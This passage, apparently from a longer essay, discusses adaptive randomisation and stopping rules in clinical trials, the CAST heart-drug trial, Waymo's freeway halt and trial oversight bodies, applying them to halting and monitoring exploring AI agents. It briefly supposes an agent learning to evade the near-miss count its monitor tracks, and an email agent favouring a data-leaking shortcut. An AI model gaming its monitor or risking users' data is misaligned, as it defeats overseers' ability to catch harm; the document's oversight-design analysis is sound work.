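Someone deciding whether to enrol would prefer the 1:3 trial, with its 25% risk of death, to the equal trial, with 30%. The 1:3 split also saves about five lives when both trials are compared over the same 293 people. In the 1:3 trial, 73 of them die. In the equal trial, 60 die among the 200 enrolled, and if the other 93 get the better drug after it ends, about 19 of them die too, for a total of 79. A hospital that counted only deaths among its trial patients would miss those 19 and prefer the equal trial.

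Counting patients outside the trial may reverse the conclusion again, because recruiting 93 more people takes time. If more than about 27 outside patients get the worse drug in that time, the additional deaths among them cancel the five lives saved. This could happen in a day with a common disease, but with a rare childhood cancer, most patients may be in the trial, leaving few outside it. Robertson and colleagues call everyone who stands to benefit from a trial's conclusions, inside or outside it, the patient horizon. They complain that researchers almost never consider its size when they choose a design.

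However many patients get the better drug, the first term of the formula alone reaches 0.004 when 60 patients get the worse one. Researchers must therefore give the worse drug to at least 60 people to know the difference this precisely, and about 12 of them will die who would have lived on the better drug. A less precise trial would cause fewer deaths, but might not persuade anyone.

The split that minimises deaths in the trial puts 46% of patients on the worse drug and saves less than one life compared with an equal split. The split that needs the fewest patients puts 55% on the worse drug, because its results vary more and so take more patients to measure. Robertson and colleagues point out that maximising statistical power favours the worse treatment whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

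Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, found similarly modest gains in simulations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, a trial that split patients equally needed 68 patients, with 37.4 expected treatment failures. A fixed 2:1 split in favour of the better treatment needed 76 patients, with 38.0 expected failures. Two adaptive rules needed 70 and 66 patients, with about 34.5 expected failures each. That is about three fewer failures than with the equal split, which would matter a good deal if failure meant death.

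A fixed 1:3 split also requires the researchers to know which drug is better. If they guess wrong, the trial needs 240 patients, of whom 180 get the worse drug and 84 are expected to die. Adaptive rules avoid this by starting near an even split, but then the earliest patients gain nothing from the adaptation.

### Whether it is fair to change the odds

This dispute resumed in 2026. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* that researchers should justify whichever design they choose on ethical grounds and stop treating fixed, equal groups as the gold standard. The statistician Colin Begg replied that response-adaptive randomisation is "explicitly unethical". In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) say Begg assumes that equipoise means a 50:50 balance of opinion, which a trial breaks as soon as it favours one treatment.

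Baas and colleagues' main counterargument is one that London, a co-author, had already made about divided experts. They argue that if 40 doctors in 100 may ethically give the usual drug to every patient they treat, a trial may give its patients some chance of getting it. If only a 50:50 split of opinion could justify randomisation, this trial would be unethical before it had enrolled anyone.

Many ethics committee members would side with Begg. In *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, Dibao-Dina, Caille and Giraudeau (2018) surveyed 148 of them about trials that assign patients to treatments with fixed but unequal odds. They classed 39% as sceptics, who objected to the design whatever the reason for it. In written answers, 73 members said that unequal odds do not respect equipoise, while only 26 said that the odds need not match the uncertainty.

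The minority argument seems to defeat the claim that only equal odds are fair. But it doesn't show that Thompson sampling's odds are fair, because the algorithm calculates them from patients' results, not from the number of experts who favor each treatment. After a long run of bad results, the algorithm might still give the worse drug to one patient in 50, even if every informed doctor had abandoned it. London's rule against impermissible gambles would forbid that. A defensible algorithm would therefore need to remove a treatment altogether once no reasonable expert would prescribe it.

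Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, finds the minority argument persuasive as a defence of unequal odds, but questions changing those odds for the patients' sake. If early results show that a drug is worse, doctors should, to be consistent, stop using it rather than use it less often. If the results are too weak to show that, they also seem too weak to justify new odds. This dilemma leaves out evidence that is strong enough to make a doctor favour one drug but not to settle which is better. A trial with equal groups also continues to give half its patients the drug that looks worse. Sim replies that researchers in such a trial judge the evidence only at planned reviews, when there is enough of it to be convincing. That reply works better for mild side effects than for deaths, because the evidence from deaths may become convincing between reviews.

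Sim also objects that adaptive allocation treats patients differently according to when they enrol. Early patients have a roughly even chance of getting the better treatment, and later ones have a higher chance. People who understand this might wait to enrol, but the sickest cannot. Another objection is that an adaptive trial may need to be so much larger that more people get the worse treatment, even though their share is smaller. In the calculation above, a 1:3 split in favour of the better drug lowers that number from 100 to 73, so the objection fails unless chance or a wrong guess sends most patients to the worse drug.

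His concerns about consent are harder to answer. Patients would have to understand that the odds of getting each treatment change, that early results can mislead and that they may still get the treatment that looks worse. They may also believe that the trial is choosing the best treatment for them personally, although assignment is still random. Sim thinks researchers should tell new and existing participants when the odds change. But patients who learn that they are on the disfavoured treatment may drop out, which would make the groups less comparable.

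Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, rely on the opposite policy. A trial needs to test its treatments evenly, but each patient wants the one that looks best, so some refuse to join. In their design, researchers collect results in a short first stage. In the main stage, they raise the odds of getting the better treatment just enough to make joining worthwhile. Patients know the rule for setting the odds but not the results. Keeping the results secret might be acceptable when the treatments differ in how fast they cure a rash, but it is much harder to defend if the odds have shifted because people died. The French inspectors condemned a similar failure to inform participants in the Rennes trial.

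### Late results and changing conditions

Adaptive allocation can also make a change in circumstances look like a treatment effect. Suppose two drugs are identical, but better nursing cuts the hospital's death rate from 40% to 20% halfway through a trial of 200 patients. The first 100 patients are split evenly. Early results happen to put the new drug slightly ahead, so the next 100 are split 1:3 in its favour. The remaining results from the first 100 then show the drugs to be level. Pooling all 200 patients would still make the new drug look better, because more of its patients were treated after the nursing improved.

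| | Usual drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 20 of 50 die (40%) | 20 of 50 die (40%) |
| Next 100 patients | 5 of 25 die (20%) | 15 of 75 die (20%) |
| All patients | 25 of 75 die (33%) | 35 of 125 die (28%) |

The new drug appears to save lives only because more of its patients arrived after the nursing improved. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100 patients on two identical treatments. Under a rule that strongly favoured the treatment that was doing better, a large change in success rates over the trial raised the false positive rate from 5% to almost 25%. Under a rule that kept the groups closer in size, the rate stayed just above 5%. Researchers can compare patients within each period, as the table does, but this usually requires more patients.

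Slow results also limit adaptive rules. If a trial enrols everyone within six months and the outcome takes a year to appear, the rule has no results to use when it assigns patients to treatments. Robertson and colleagues report simulations in which delay barely affected a trial's power, its chance of detecting a difference between treatments, if more than 60% of results arrived before recruitment ended. But patients who enrol before the results arrive still miss any benefit from adaptation.

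Researchers can use an earlier sign of success instead, such as whether an infection has cleared after a week. This is risky when the harm comes later. Fialuridine took weeks to cause liver failure, so an algorithm that relied on first-week results could assign more and more patients to such a drug while the damage built up.

### Learning algorithms inside trials

Several trials have let an algorithm change patients' odds of receiving each treatment. REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments that researchers later extended to COVID-19, used a Bayesian rule of the same family as Thompson sampling. Baas and colleagues list endTB, a trial of tuberculosis treatments published in 2025, as a recent example of response-adaptive randomisation. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 39 completed or ongoing trials of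 this kind. Some of them provided key evidence for approving new drugs, including lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease. In another review of 65 trials, 71% lacked a clear explanation of how the statistics were implemented, which makes it hard for an ethics committee to learn from them.

In these trials, people fix the treatments and the updating rule in advance, and the algorithm controls only the odds of a patient getting each treatment. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Noy Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the algorithm more control. The trial begins with ordinary equal randomisation, and only the results from this stage are used to judge whether the drug works. A learning algorithm then chooses which patients to enrol and which treatment each one gets, focusing on patients whose responses are hardest for it to predict. The aim is to learn more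 about groups that trials often neglect.

The researchers tested this only on artificial and partly artificial data, not on patients. The partly artificial data described patients who had COVID-19 or took warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is difficult to get right. The first stage protects the quality of the evidence, but the second stage isn't designed to keep people away from the worse treatment. It may even select the patients whom a wrong dose is most likely to injure, if they are also the hardest to predict. The model also assumes that each outcome is visible immediately, so it doesn't account for delayed harm.

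### The first harm comes before the lesson

An adaptive rule can reduce how many people get a worse option once the results show that it is worse. If the option is worse because it carries a risk of a rare, irreversible harm, the results won't show this until someone has been harmed.

Until then, the rule may increase exposure to harm. Suppose an email agent can complete a task in two ways. The quick way succeeds 90% of the time but leaks private data 1% of the time. The slow way succeeds 60% of the time and never leaks anything. If the agent splits 200 tasks evenly, it uses the quick way 100 times, and the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If it instead learns to favor the quick way because it completes more tasks, and uses it 180 times, the chance rises to 84%. A heavy penalty for leaks would steer the agent away from the quick way, but only after a leak had exposed someone's data.

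Running many copies makes this worse. If 1,000 copies each choose with even odds before any result comes back, about 500 will take the quick way and will likely cause about five leaks. In a trial that enrols one patient at a time, staff could change course after the first death.

The Boston doctors decided in advance how many deaths they would accept in either group. For an agent that might leak data, even one leak may be too many, so the operator has to limit how often the agent uses the quick way. If each use carries a 1% risk of a leak, keeping the chance of any leak below 5% means allowing at most five uses. Five uses are too few to measure a success rate, let alone a 1% risk, so the operator would need to know about that risk before the agent started choosing.

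## When to stop

A cap of five uses ends an experiment after the fifth use, whatever the results. Most trials also have a stopping rule, a condition in the protocol under which the trial pauses or ends early. The data monitoring committee applies it at its periodic reviews, called interim analyses or looks.

### Why repeated looks are not free

Suppose two drugs are equally good, and researchers will announce a difference if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the drugs are equal, so testing once at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the researchers test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. A gap produced by chance can shrink as more data come in, but researchers who stop at the first large gap don't collect those data.

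*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-alarm rates above 8% in simulated online experiments when the results were checked twice, and above 11% when they were checked four times. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)* gives 23% for five checks, but that figure applies to checks on five separate groups of patients. Repeated checks on one growing group share much of their data, so their results tend to agree and the false-alarm rate is lower.

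Software makes it easy to check results, and an agent's operator might do so after every action. With no limit on the number of checks, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if there is no real effect.

### Where to draw the line

The usual remedy is to require a smaller p-value at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the three best-known sets of thresholds, or boundaries. With five equally spaced looks, a trial may stop if the p-value falls below these values:

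| Look | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Let *z* be the observed difference divided by its standard error. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Pocock's rule keeps the required *z* constant, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts high and falls as data accumulate. At look *k* of five, the trial stops if

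$$|z_k| \ge 2.41 \ \text{(Pocock)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad |z_k| \ge 2.04\sqrt{5/k} \ \text{(O'Brien–Fleming)}$$

Suppose each of two groups gains 100 patients between looks, and 30% of all patients die. At the first look there are 60 deaths. Pocock's rule stops the trial if the deaths split 22 to 38 between the groups, Haybittle–Peto if they split 19 to 41, and O'Brien–Fleming only if they split 15 to 45.

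Pocock's rule therefore protects patients soonest when one treatment is much worse. Its disadvantage is a stricter final test, so a final split of 134 deaths to 166 counts as a difference under the other two rules but not under Pocock's. O'Brien–Fleming barely changes the final test and rarely stops a trial over early swings, so it suits researchers who want a firm answer. But when the outcome is death, a split of 15 to 45 among the first 200 patients is a lot of harm to require before stopping. Haybittle–Peto is the simplest. Its early looks use up so little of the allowed 5% false-alarm rate that researchers often leave the final threshold unchanged, although the true rate is then slightly higher than 5%.

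All three rules assume that the committee reviews the data on a fixed timetable, which real trials seldom keep. Alpha-spending functions relax this assumption by setting how much of the 5% false-positive risk researchers may use by the time a given share of the data is in. One common function, which imitates O'Brien–Fleming, allows about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points by the halfway point. If the committee meets late, it recalculates the threshold from the data it has by then.

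### Checking at any time

An agent that runs indefinitely has no final analysis of its data. It needs a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever someone decides to stop, and one such measure works like a series of bets.

Suppose an operator wants to test the claim that no more than 1% of an agent's actions are near misses, meaning events that did no serious harm but show that serious harm was possible. An observer starts with $1 and bets against the claim. Each near miss multiplies the money by 4, and each clean action multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. If the rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair:

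$$0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.96}{0.99} = 1$$

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The operator can therefore check after every action and halt the agent at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the agent's whole life. Three near misses in the first 40 actions would be enough to halt the agent. The 5% limit holds even if the actions aren't independent, as long as the risk of each one, given everything before it, is at most 1% when the claim is true.

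This freedom usually requires more data than a trial with a few planned looks would need to reach a conclusion. The bet can also be slow to detect that an agent has become less safe. After 1,000 actions without a near miss, the observer has almost no money left and would need 25 near misses in a row to reach $20. An operator should therefore start a new bet whenever the agent is updated, and accept a separate 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

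### Harm, benefit and futility

Researchers usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Evidence of benefit has to be strong enough to persuade doctors to change how they treat everyone. A trial that stops early for benefit may also be too small to reveal even a fairly common harm, according to the PetSORT guideline. If the new drug looks harmful, patients can return to the usual one, and proving exactly how harmful the new drug is would injure more of them.

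The hospital could combine two boundaries, using O'Brien–Fleming for benefit and Pocock for harm. At the first look, 38 deaths on the new drug against 22 on the usual one would end the trial, but the trial would continue if those numbers were reversed. The looser boundary for harm will discard some good drugs after an unlucky start, and future patients will go without them. It makes most sense when the usual treatment is tolerable.

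Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. Suppose at the third look 87 of 300 patients on the new drug have died, against 93 of 300 on the usual one. If the remaining patients follow the same pattern, the chance of crossing the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold is about 2%. If the drug really lowers the death rate from 34% to 26%, and the early results were bad luck, the chance is about 20%. The committee must choose between these assumptions before it can call the trial futile.

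The choice of boundary can also determine whether a trial stops for futility. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyses a completed trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the second look, the disease was progressing or killing patients in one group at about 87% or 88% of the rate in the other. The trial would have stopped for futility under the Pocock design, which had a limit of 85%, but continued under the O'Brien–Fleming design, which had a limit of 88%. The O'Brien–Fleming design also needed 702 patients instead of 838.

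Futility is a reason for an exploring agent to stop trying an action, even one that has hurt nobody. If 50 more tries couldn't change what the hospital does, they would put 50 patients at risk for nothing.

### Who pays for an early answer

Once a drug seems to work, each additional patient in the control group may be missing an effective treatment. Stopping the trial lets those patients, and patients outside the trial, receive the drug. But *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* warns that the committee must also consider later patients, because a trial stopped early may exaggerate the drug's benefit and end before slower side effects appear.

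The stopping rule causes the exaggeration. Suppose a new drug lowers the death rate by 8 percentage points. Under Pocock's rule, the trial above can stop for benefit at its first look only if the observed death rate is at least about 16 points lower with the drug. About one in eight such trials will stop then, and each will show at least double the true benefit.

*Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* set out the plan for a large study of this bias, after an earlier review had found that stopped trials often reported implausibly large effects, especially when few events had occurred. The study, which Dirk Bassler and colleagues published in 2010, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if the other trials showed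 a drug cutting deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would show a cut of about 43%. The difference was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule did not remove it.

Statisticians including Steven Goodman and Donald Berry replied that this comparison was itself biased. For example, suppose a drug saves 8 lives per 100 patients, but each half of a trial shows either 4 or 12, with equal chances. Researchers stop a trial if the first half shows 12, so the stopped trials all show 12. The other trials show 4 in the first half and average 8 in the second, so they average 6 overall. Comparing 12 with 6 suggests that the stopped trials double the drug's true benefit, when they overstate it by half. Averaging all the trials, weighted by size, gives exactly 8, because the stopped ones have half as many patients.

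The reply seems right about the size of the bias, and its advice to look at all the trials together is good. That advice doesn't help when the stopped trial is the only one, as is common for a new treatment, and stopping early may discourage anyone from running another.

Baas and colleagues argue for writing the stopping rule before the trial, when researchers can decide how much evidence would make further harm to participants avoidable and can plan for the bias. Without a rule, a committee may stop too late or raise the false-alarm rate. A company that wants to keep its agent running has a reason to loosen the rule after a bad result.

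### The heart drugs that worked and killed

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing this idea in 1987. The drugs it tested included flecainide, which the FDA had approved in 1985 for a serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

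*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which doctors assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to have died (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Researchers stopped both drugs in 1989.

The drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats. A learning agent rewarded for a steadier heart trace would have counted nearly every prescription as a success, and adaptive allocation would have assigned more patients to the drugs. Only comparing deaths in the drug and placebo groups revealed the harm. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed those deaths on the patients' heart disease.

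In 1989, the CAST researchers dropped the two drugs but went on testing a third, moricizine, against a placebo. They stopped that trial in 1992 because more patients were dying on moricizine too. In hindsight, the first warning applied to more than two drugs. But people can also read too much into a stop. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to heart conditions that CAST had not studied.

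### When one event is already too many

CAST's researchers could recognise the danger only by comparing deaths. If even one death is unacceptable, a stopping rule based on deaths will always trigger too late, so the operator needs a warning that comes before the harm.

Near misses are the most direct warning. The hospital's program might order a fatal combination that a pharmacist catches. Suppose one dangerous order in 20 gets past the pharmacist and kills someone. If the hospital halts the program after *m* near misses, the chance that somebody dies first is

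$$1 - 0.95^m$$

which is 5% for one near miss and 14% for three. This only works if staff recognise near misses and record them. If halts also lower the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid whatever the monitor counts instead of the danger, so the count should come from software that the agent can't change, and halts should not affect its reward.

An agent breaches its scope when it acts outside the range the committee approved. If the approval covers only adults and the agent gives the new drug to an infant, the hospital should halt the agent even if the infant recovers. The committee relied on evidence about adults, and one good outcome is no substitute for comparable evidence about infants.

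Rising uncertainty is a vaguer signal. More patients might be unlike any in the program's records, or its predictions might get worse. If it predicts that 45% of patients will recover and only 30% do, something has changed, whether or not the drug has harmed anyone. But an agent can be confident and wrong, for example when some patients lack an unknown enzyme and it can't distinguish them from the others.

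Some harms come without any of these warnings. No rule about near misses could have helped the volunteers in the London antibody trial, because they had all received the drug before anyone fell ill.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether an operator who fears irreversible harm should halt at the slightest warning depends on what people lose during the halt.

Suppose the hospital treats 20 patients a day with a program that chooses the new drug when it is suitable. During a one-day halt they all get the usual drug, and 3 more of them die, because the new drug saves 15 more patients in every 100. On one day in 100, a fault appears in the program. If staff halt it that day, they find the fault in time. If they don't, it kills 30 people over the following weeks. A normal day brings 0.2 near misses on average, and a day with a fault brings 3. If near misses occur independently, 1,000 days turn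 out like this:

| Halt after | False alarms | Faults missed | Deaths from both | Deaths if a false alarm costs 0.1 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One near miss | 179 | 0.5 | 553 | 33 |
| Two near misses | 17 | 2.0 | 112 | 61 |
| Three near misses | 1 | 4.2 | 130 | 127 |
| Never | 0 | 10 | 300 | 300 |

Halting at every near miss leads to more deaths than never halting, because it so often stops the program when nothing is wrong. Waiting for a second near miss before halting is best. If the usual drug were almost as good, so that a false alarm led to only 0.1 deaths, halting at the first near miss would be best.

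The general rule is to halt when the probability *p* of a fault satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed fault}}$$

Here the right-hand side is 3/30, so the threshold is about 9%. The probability of a fault is 0.9% after exactly one near miss in a day, 12% after two, and 67% after three.

An email agent is closer to the last column of the table. A needless halt delays some messages, while a missed fault could expose a client's medical records, so its operator can accept many false alarms. The operator still has to keep them rare enough that staff don't dismiss them, as the code reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues may have done. The calculation adds up deaths regardless of who dies, so it should not override the stricter limit on risks to bystanders.

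### Waymo leaves the freeway

In November 2026, a regulator and then a company halted part of a large AI system's work after events that had injured nobody. That spring, the safety committee at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had already restricted freeway driving after each of two groups of events. Waymo's filing in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six cars that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

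*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three followed a software update that Waymo made on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

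On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 and another that had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on city streets continued, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel also continued.

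Waymo says that the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries. They were near misses, since construction workers use those lanes, and a rule that required an injury before a halt would have left the cars on the freeway. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving twice in the spring for the same kind of error. A rule that treated any entry into a closed lane as a breach of scope would have stopped the cars sooner, in October.

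Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before it can return to California's freeways. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

"Reliably" needs a number. Miles driven without trouble are weak evidence of this unless the cars met closed lanes. If the old software entered one closed lane in every 1,000 it met, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters in a row to be 95% confident that the new software is better. Simulations and closed tracks could supply many of them, though they may leave out conditions that matter on real roads. Another case suggests that an update alone is weak evidence that a problem is fixed. Federal investigators are asking why Waymo's cars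 kept passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

The pause may also cause harm. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though that figure covers all its driverless miles and may not hold on freeways. Suppose it does, and human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles. If the pause moves ten million miles of trips to human drivers, about eight more injury crashes will follow. That is a reason to return to freeways quickly. But a quick return would benefit passengers and other motorists, while it could endanger the construction workers in the closed lanes, who gain nothing from the rides.

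### Pausing, narrowing and ending

A pause stops the activity while people investigate, and leaves open whether it will resume. Narrowing removes some permitted actions and keeps the rest. Ending stops the activity permanently. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides, which narrowed its overall service to city streets. CAST's researchers narrowed their trial to one drug and later ended it.

Narrowing the experiment is the least disruptive response when people know what went wrong and can exclude it. For example, new California rules let emergency officials tell a company to make its driverless cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. When nobody knows the cause, a pause is safer because the restriction may miss it, as happened when CAST continued with moricizine. Ending the experiment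 makes sense when no result it could still produce would justify its risk.

Any of these can do irreversible harm if it interrupts an action halfway. A car that stops dead in a freeway lane may cause the crash that stopping was supposed to prevent. An agent moving a hospital's records destroys them if it halts after deleting the old copy but before writing the new one. A program that adjusts a ventilator can't simply switch off. Suddenly stopping a drug can also harm trial patients whose bodies have adapted to it.

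A plan for halting the agent must cover actions already under way. The agent might finish a step, reverse it or hand it to a person, and the operator should test each of these options before the agent takes its first irreversible action. A hospital that halts a program for choosing drugs also needs doctors ready to choose them the same day. It should keep monitoring the patients already treated, since some of the harm may not have appeared yet.

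## Who approves, watches and can halt the experiment

A plan for halting an agent works only if somebody is willing and able to use it. Waymo had twice restricted its own freeway driving before a state regulator stepped in. Drug trials divide the responsibility for halting a trial among several bodies, partly because the people who run it usually want it to continue.

### Six roles in a trial

Besides the sponsor, the regulator and the two committees, a trial has investigators, the doctors who run it at each hospital. Researchers also record their plans on a public website, called a registry, before the trial starts.

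| Body | What it sees | When it acts | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Patients at one site, often without knowing who gets which treatment | Every day | Can take a patient off the treatment, but can't stop the trial elsewhere |
| Sponsor | Data from all sites, usually without the treatment labels | Throughout | Can pause or end the trial, or change it with approval |
| Ethics committee | The protocol, consent forms and reports of unexpected problems | Before the start, before changes and at periodic reviews | Can refuse, suspend or withdraw approval |
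| Data monitoring committee | Results for each treatment | At planned meetings, or sooner in an emergency | Nothing, since it only advises the sponsor |
| Regulator | The application, reports of serious reactions and whatever inspectors request | Before the start and at any time afterwards | Can halt the trial or refuse to approve the drug |
| Public registry | The plan and, later, a summary of results | Before the first subject enrols | Nothing by itself, though leading journals refuse unregistered trials |

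Only the data monitoring committee routinely sees how each treatment is doing while the trial runs, and it can only give advice. The bodies that can stop the trial are mostly kept from seeing those results deliberately. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing slightly better might end the trial at a convenient moment, and doctors who knew might steer patients towards the drug.

The division can also delay a halt. In Rennes, the health authority could have stopped the dosing, but the companies did not alert it until four days after the first volunteer was hospitalised. American sponsors have up to seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. That would have been too slow for the Rennes volunteers, who were taking the drug daily.

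### How a monitoring committee works

American rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research without consent, though sponsors often set one up for large trials in which patients may die. Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomised trials published in leading journals before 2005. Only 576, about a third, used such a committee or examined interim results.

The committee usually has at least three members, including doctors who know the disease and a statistician. None of them should work on the trial or profit from its result, although the sponsor normally pays for their time. Before the first review they agree on a charter, which fixes the meeting dates, the contents of the reports, the stopping boundaries and who receives the committee's advice. A typical meeting then goes as follows:

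1. A statistician outside the trial team, who knows which patients got which treatment, prepares an open report and a closed one.
2. In the open session, members and the sponsor discuss recruitment, missing data and pooled totals, such as 60 deaths among 200 patients.
3. The sponsor leaves, and the members read the closed report. It might show 38 deaths on the new drug and 22 on the usual one.
4. The members advise the sponsor to continue, modify or stop the trial, normally without giving the figures.

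A sponsor told only to "continue" can't tell whether the deaths are split 30 to 30 or 33 to 27 between the trial's two arms, so it has little information to exploit or leak.

The sponsor may refuse the monitoring board's advice, but if it refused advice to stop, it would have to defend that decision to the regulator and the ethics committees, and perhaps in court if more patients died. Board members can also raise their concerns with others. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. That night the monitoring board told the company and government health agencies that the figure might rest on outdated data. One agency published the concern within hours, and later that week the company reported 76%. The board couldn't correct the announcement itself, but it knew the data and could alert agencies that the company couldn't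 ignore.

### Fixed rules and judgment

Many changes to a trial need no vote, because the protocol already determines the next dose, the new odds of assignment or the result that ends the trial. Baas and colleagues think the committee's job in these cases is to check that staff follow the rule, not to reconsider it. If members overrule it without a clear safety reason, the false-alarm rate can rise and regulators may be unable to interpret the data. For instance, a committee that keeps a failing treatment in the trial on a hunch gives it another chance to appear effective by luck.

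Other events call for judgment, such as news from another trial that the same drug causes strokes, or a laboratory's discovery that it mixed up its samples. Begg objected that Baas and colleagues wanted designs "set in stone". They replied that unforeseen events will always need a committee's judgment, but that researchers should write rules for the uncertainties they can foresee instead of relying on the committee to rescue a badly planned trial. Even with good rules, CAST's committee would have had to judge what the deaths on two drugs implied for the third.

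Letting a committee stop a trial at its own discretion is less dangerous than letting it continue one past a stopping rule. Halting a trial because of harm can't create a false claim that the drug works. Ignoring a stopping rule puts more people at risk, and a committee may do so because somebody hopes the results will improve. For an exploring agent, this suggests letting reviewers tighten its limits on judgment alone, but loosen them only under conditions written in advance. Needless halts would still do some harm, and in the hospital they could lead to deaths.

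### A counterpart for an exploring agent

The table sets out a similar structure for the hospital's program. Entries marked "Inference" extend trial practice rather than describe an existing arrangement or a published proposal.

| Part | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | List the drugs and patients the program may combine, its budget of irreversible actions and its stopping rules | Test plans and software permissions exist; putting all of this in one document is an inference |
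| Prior approval | Have outsiders approve that range before the program starts | Exists for research on people and some European tests, but not for most agents |
| Automatic halt | Stop the program when it leaves the range or spends its budget | Simple versions exist; shared budgets are proposals that researchers have tried in simulation |
| Independent reviewers | Watch live results and order a halt | Outside reviewers exist at two AI companies; their power to halt is an inference |
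| Incident reports | Tell an outside authority about harm and near misses | Exists for some products and tests; covering all agents' near misses is an inference |
| Register | Record each experiment before it starts, and its result | Exists for some European tests; a public register for all risky exploration is an inference |

American ethics committees already have guidance on approving AI research. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) lists questions for them, drawn up by a task force that included staff from hospitals, drug companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A committee first asks whether the work is research, defined as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and then whether it involves human participants. If both are true, it asks how the researchers will use the AI, what is known about it and how risky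 it is. A program that recommends a drug that could be fatal poses more than minimal risk, so the full committee would have to review it.

The hospital could avoid all this at the first question, because work meant only to improve a local service generally doesn't count as research. An exploring program might start without any review if its owners described it that way. A company testing an email agent on its own systems might avoid review at the second question, because it isn't studying people. The task force also warns that committees may lack complete information about proprietary algorithms, and advises them to ask for more detail or consult experts. That advice seems too mild for irreversible actions, because a committee that can't find out when a program explores has no basis for approving the risk.

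Once the program is running, software has to do most of the monitoring. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for programs that look for brain bleeds in scans. Five independently built models analyze the same scan, and the share that agree with the main program serves as a confidence score. If few agree, the radiologist looks more closely or asks for a second opinion. The monitor doesn't need access to the main program's internals, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

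Fang and colleagues tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. Alerts helped whenever the main program reported a bleed. When it reported none and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains. For example, suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, it raises 80 useful alerts and 45 false ones, but if only five are wrong, it raises four useful alerts and about 50 false ones. Agreement is also weak evidence about a new drug, because five models trained on old records may all lack the same information.

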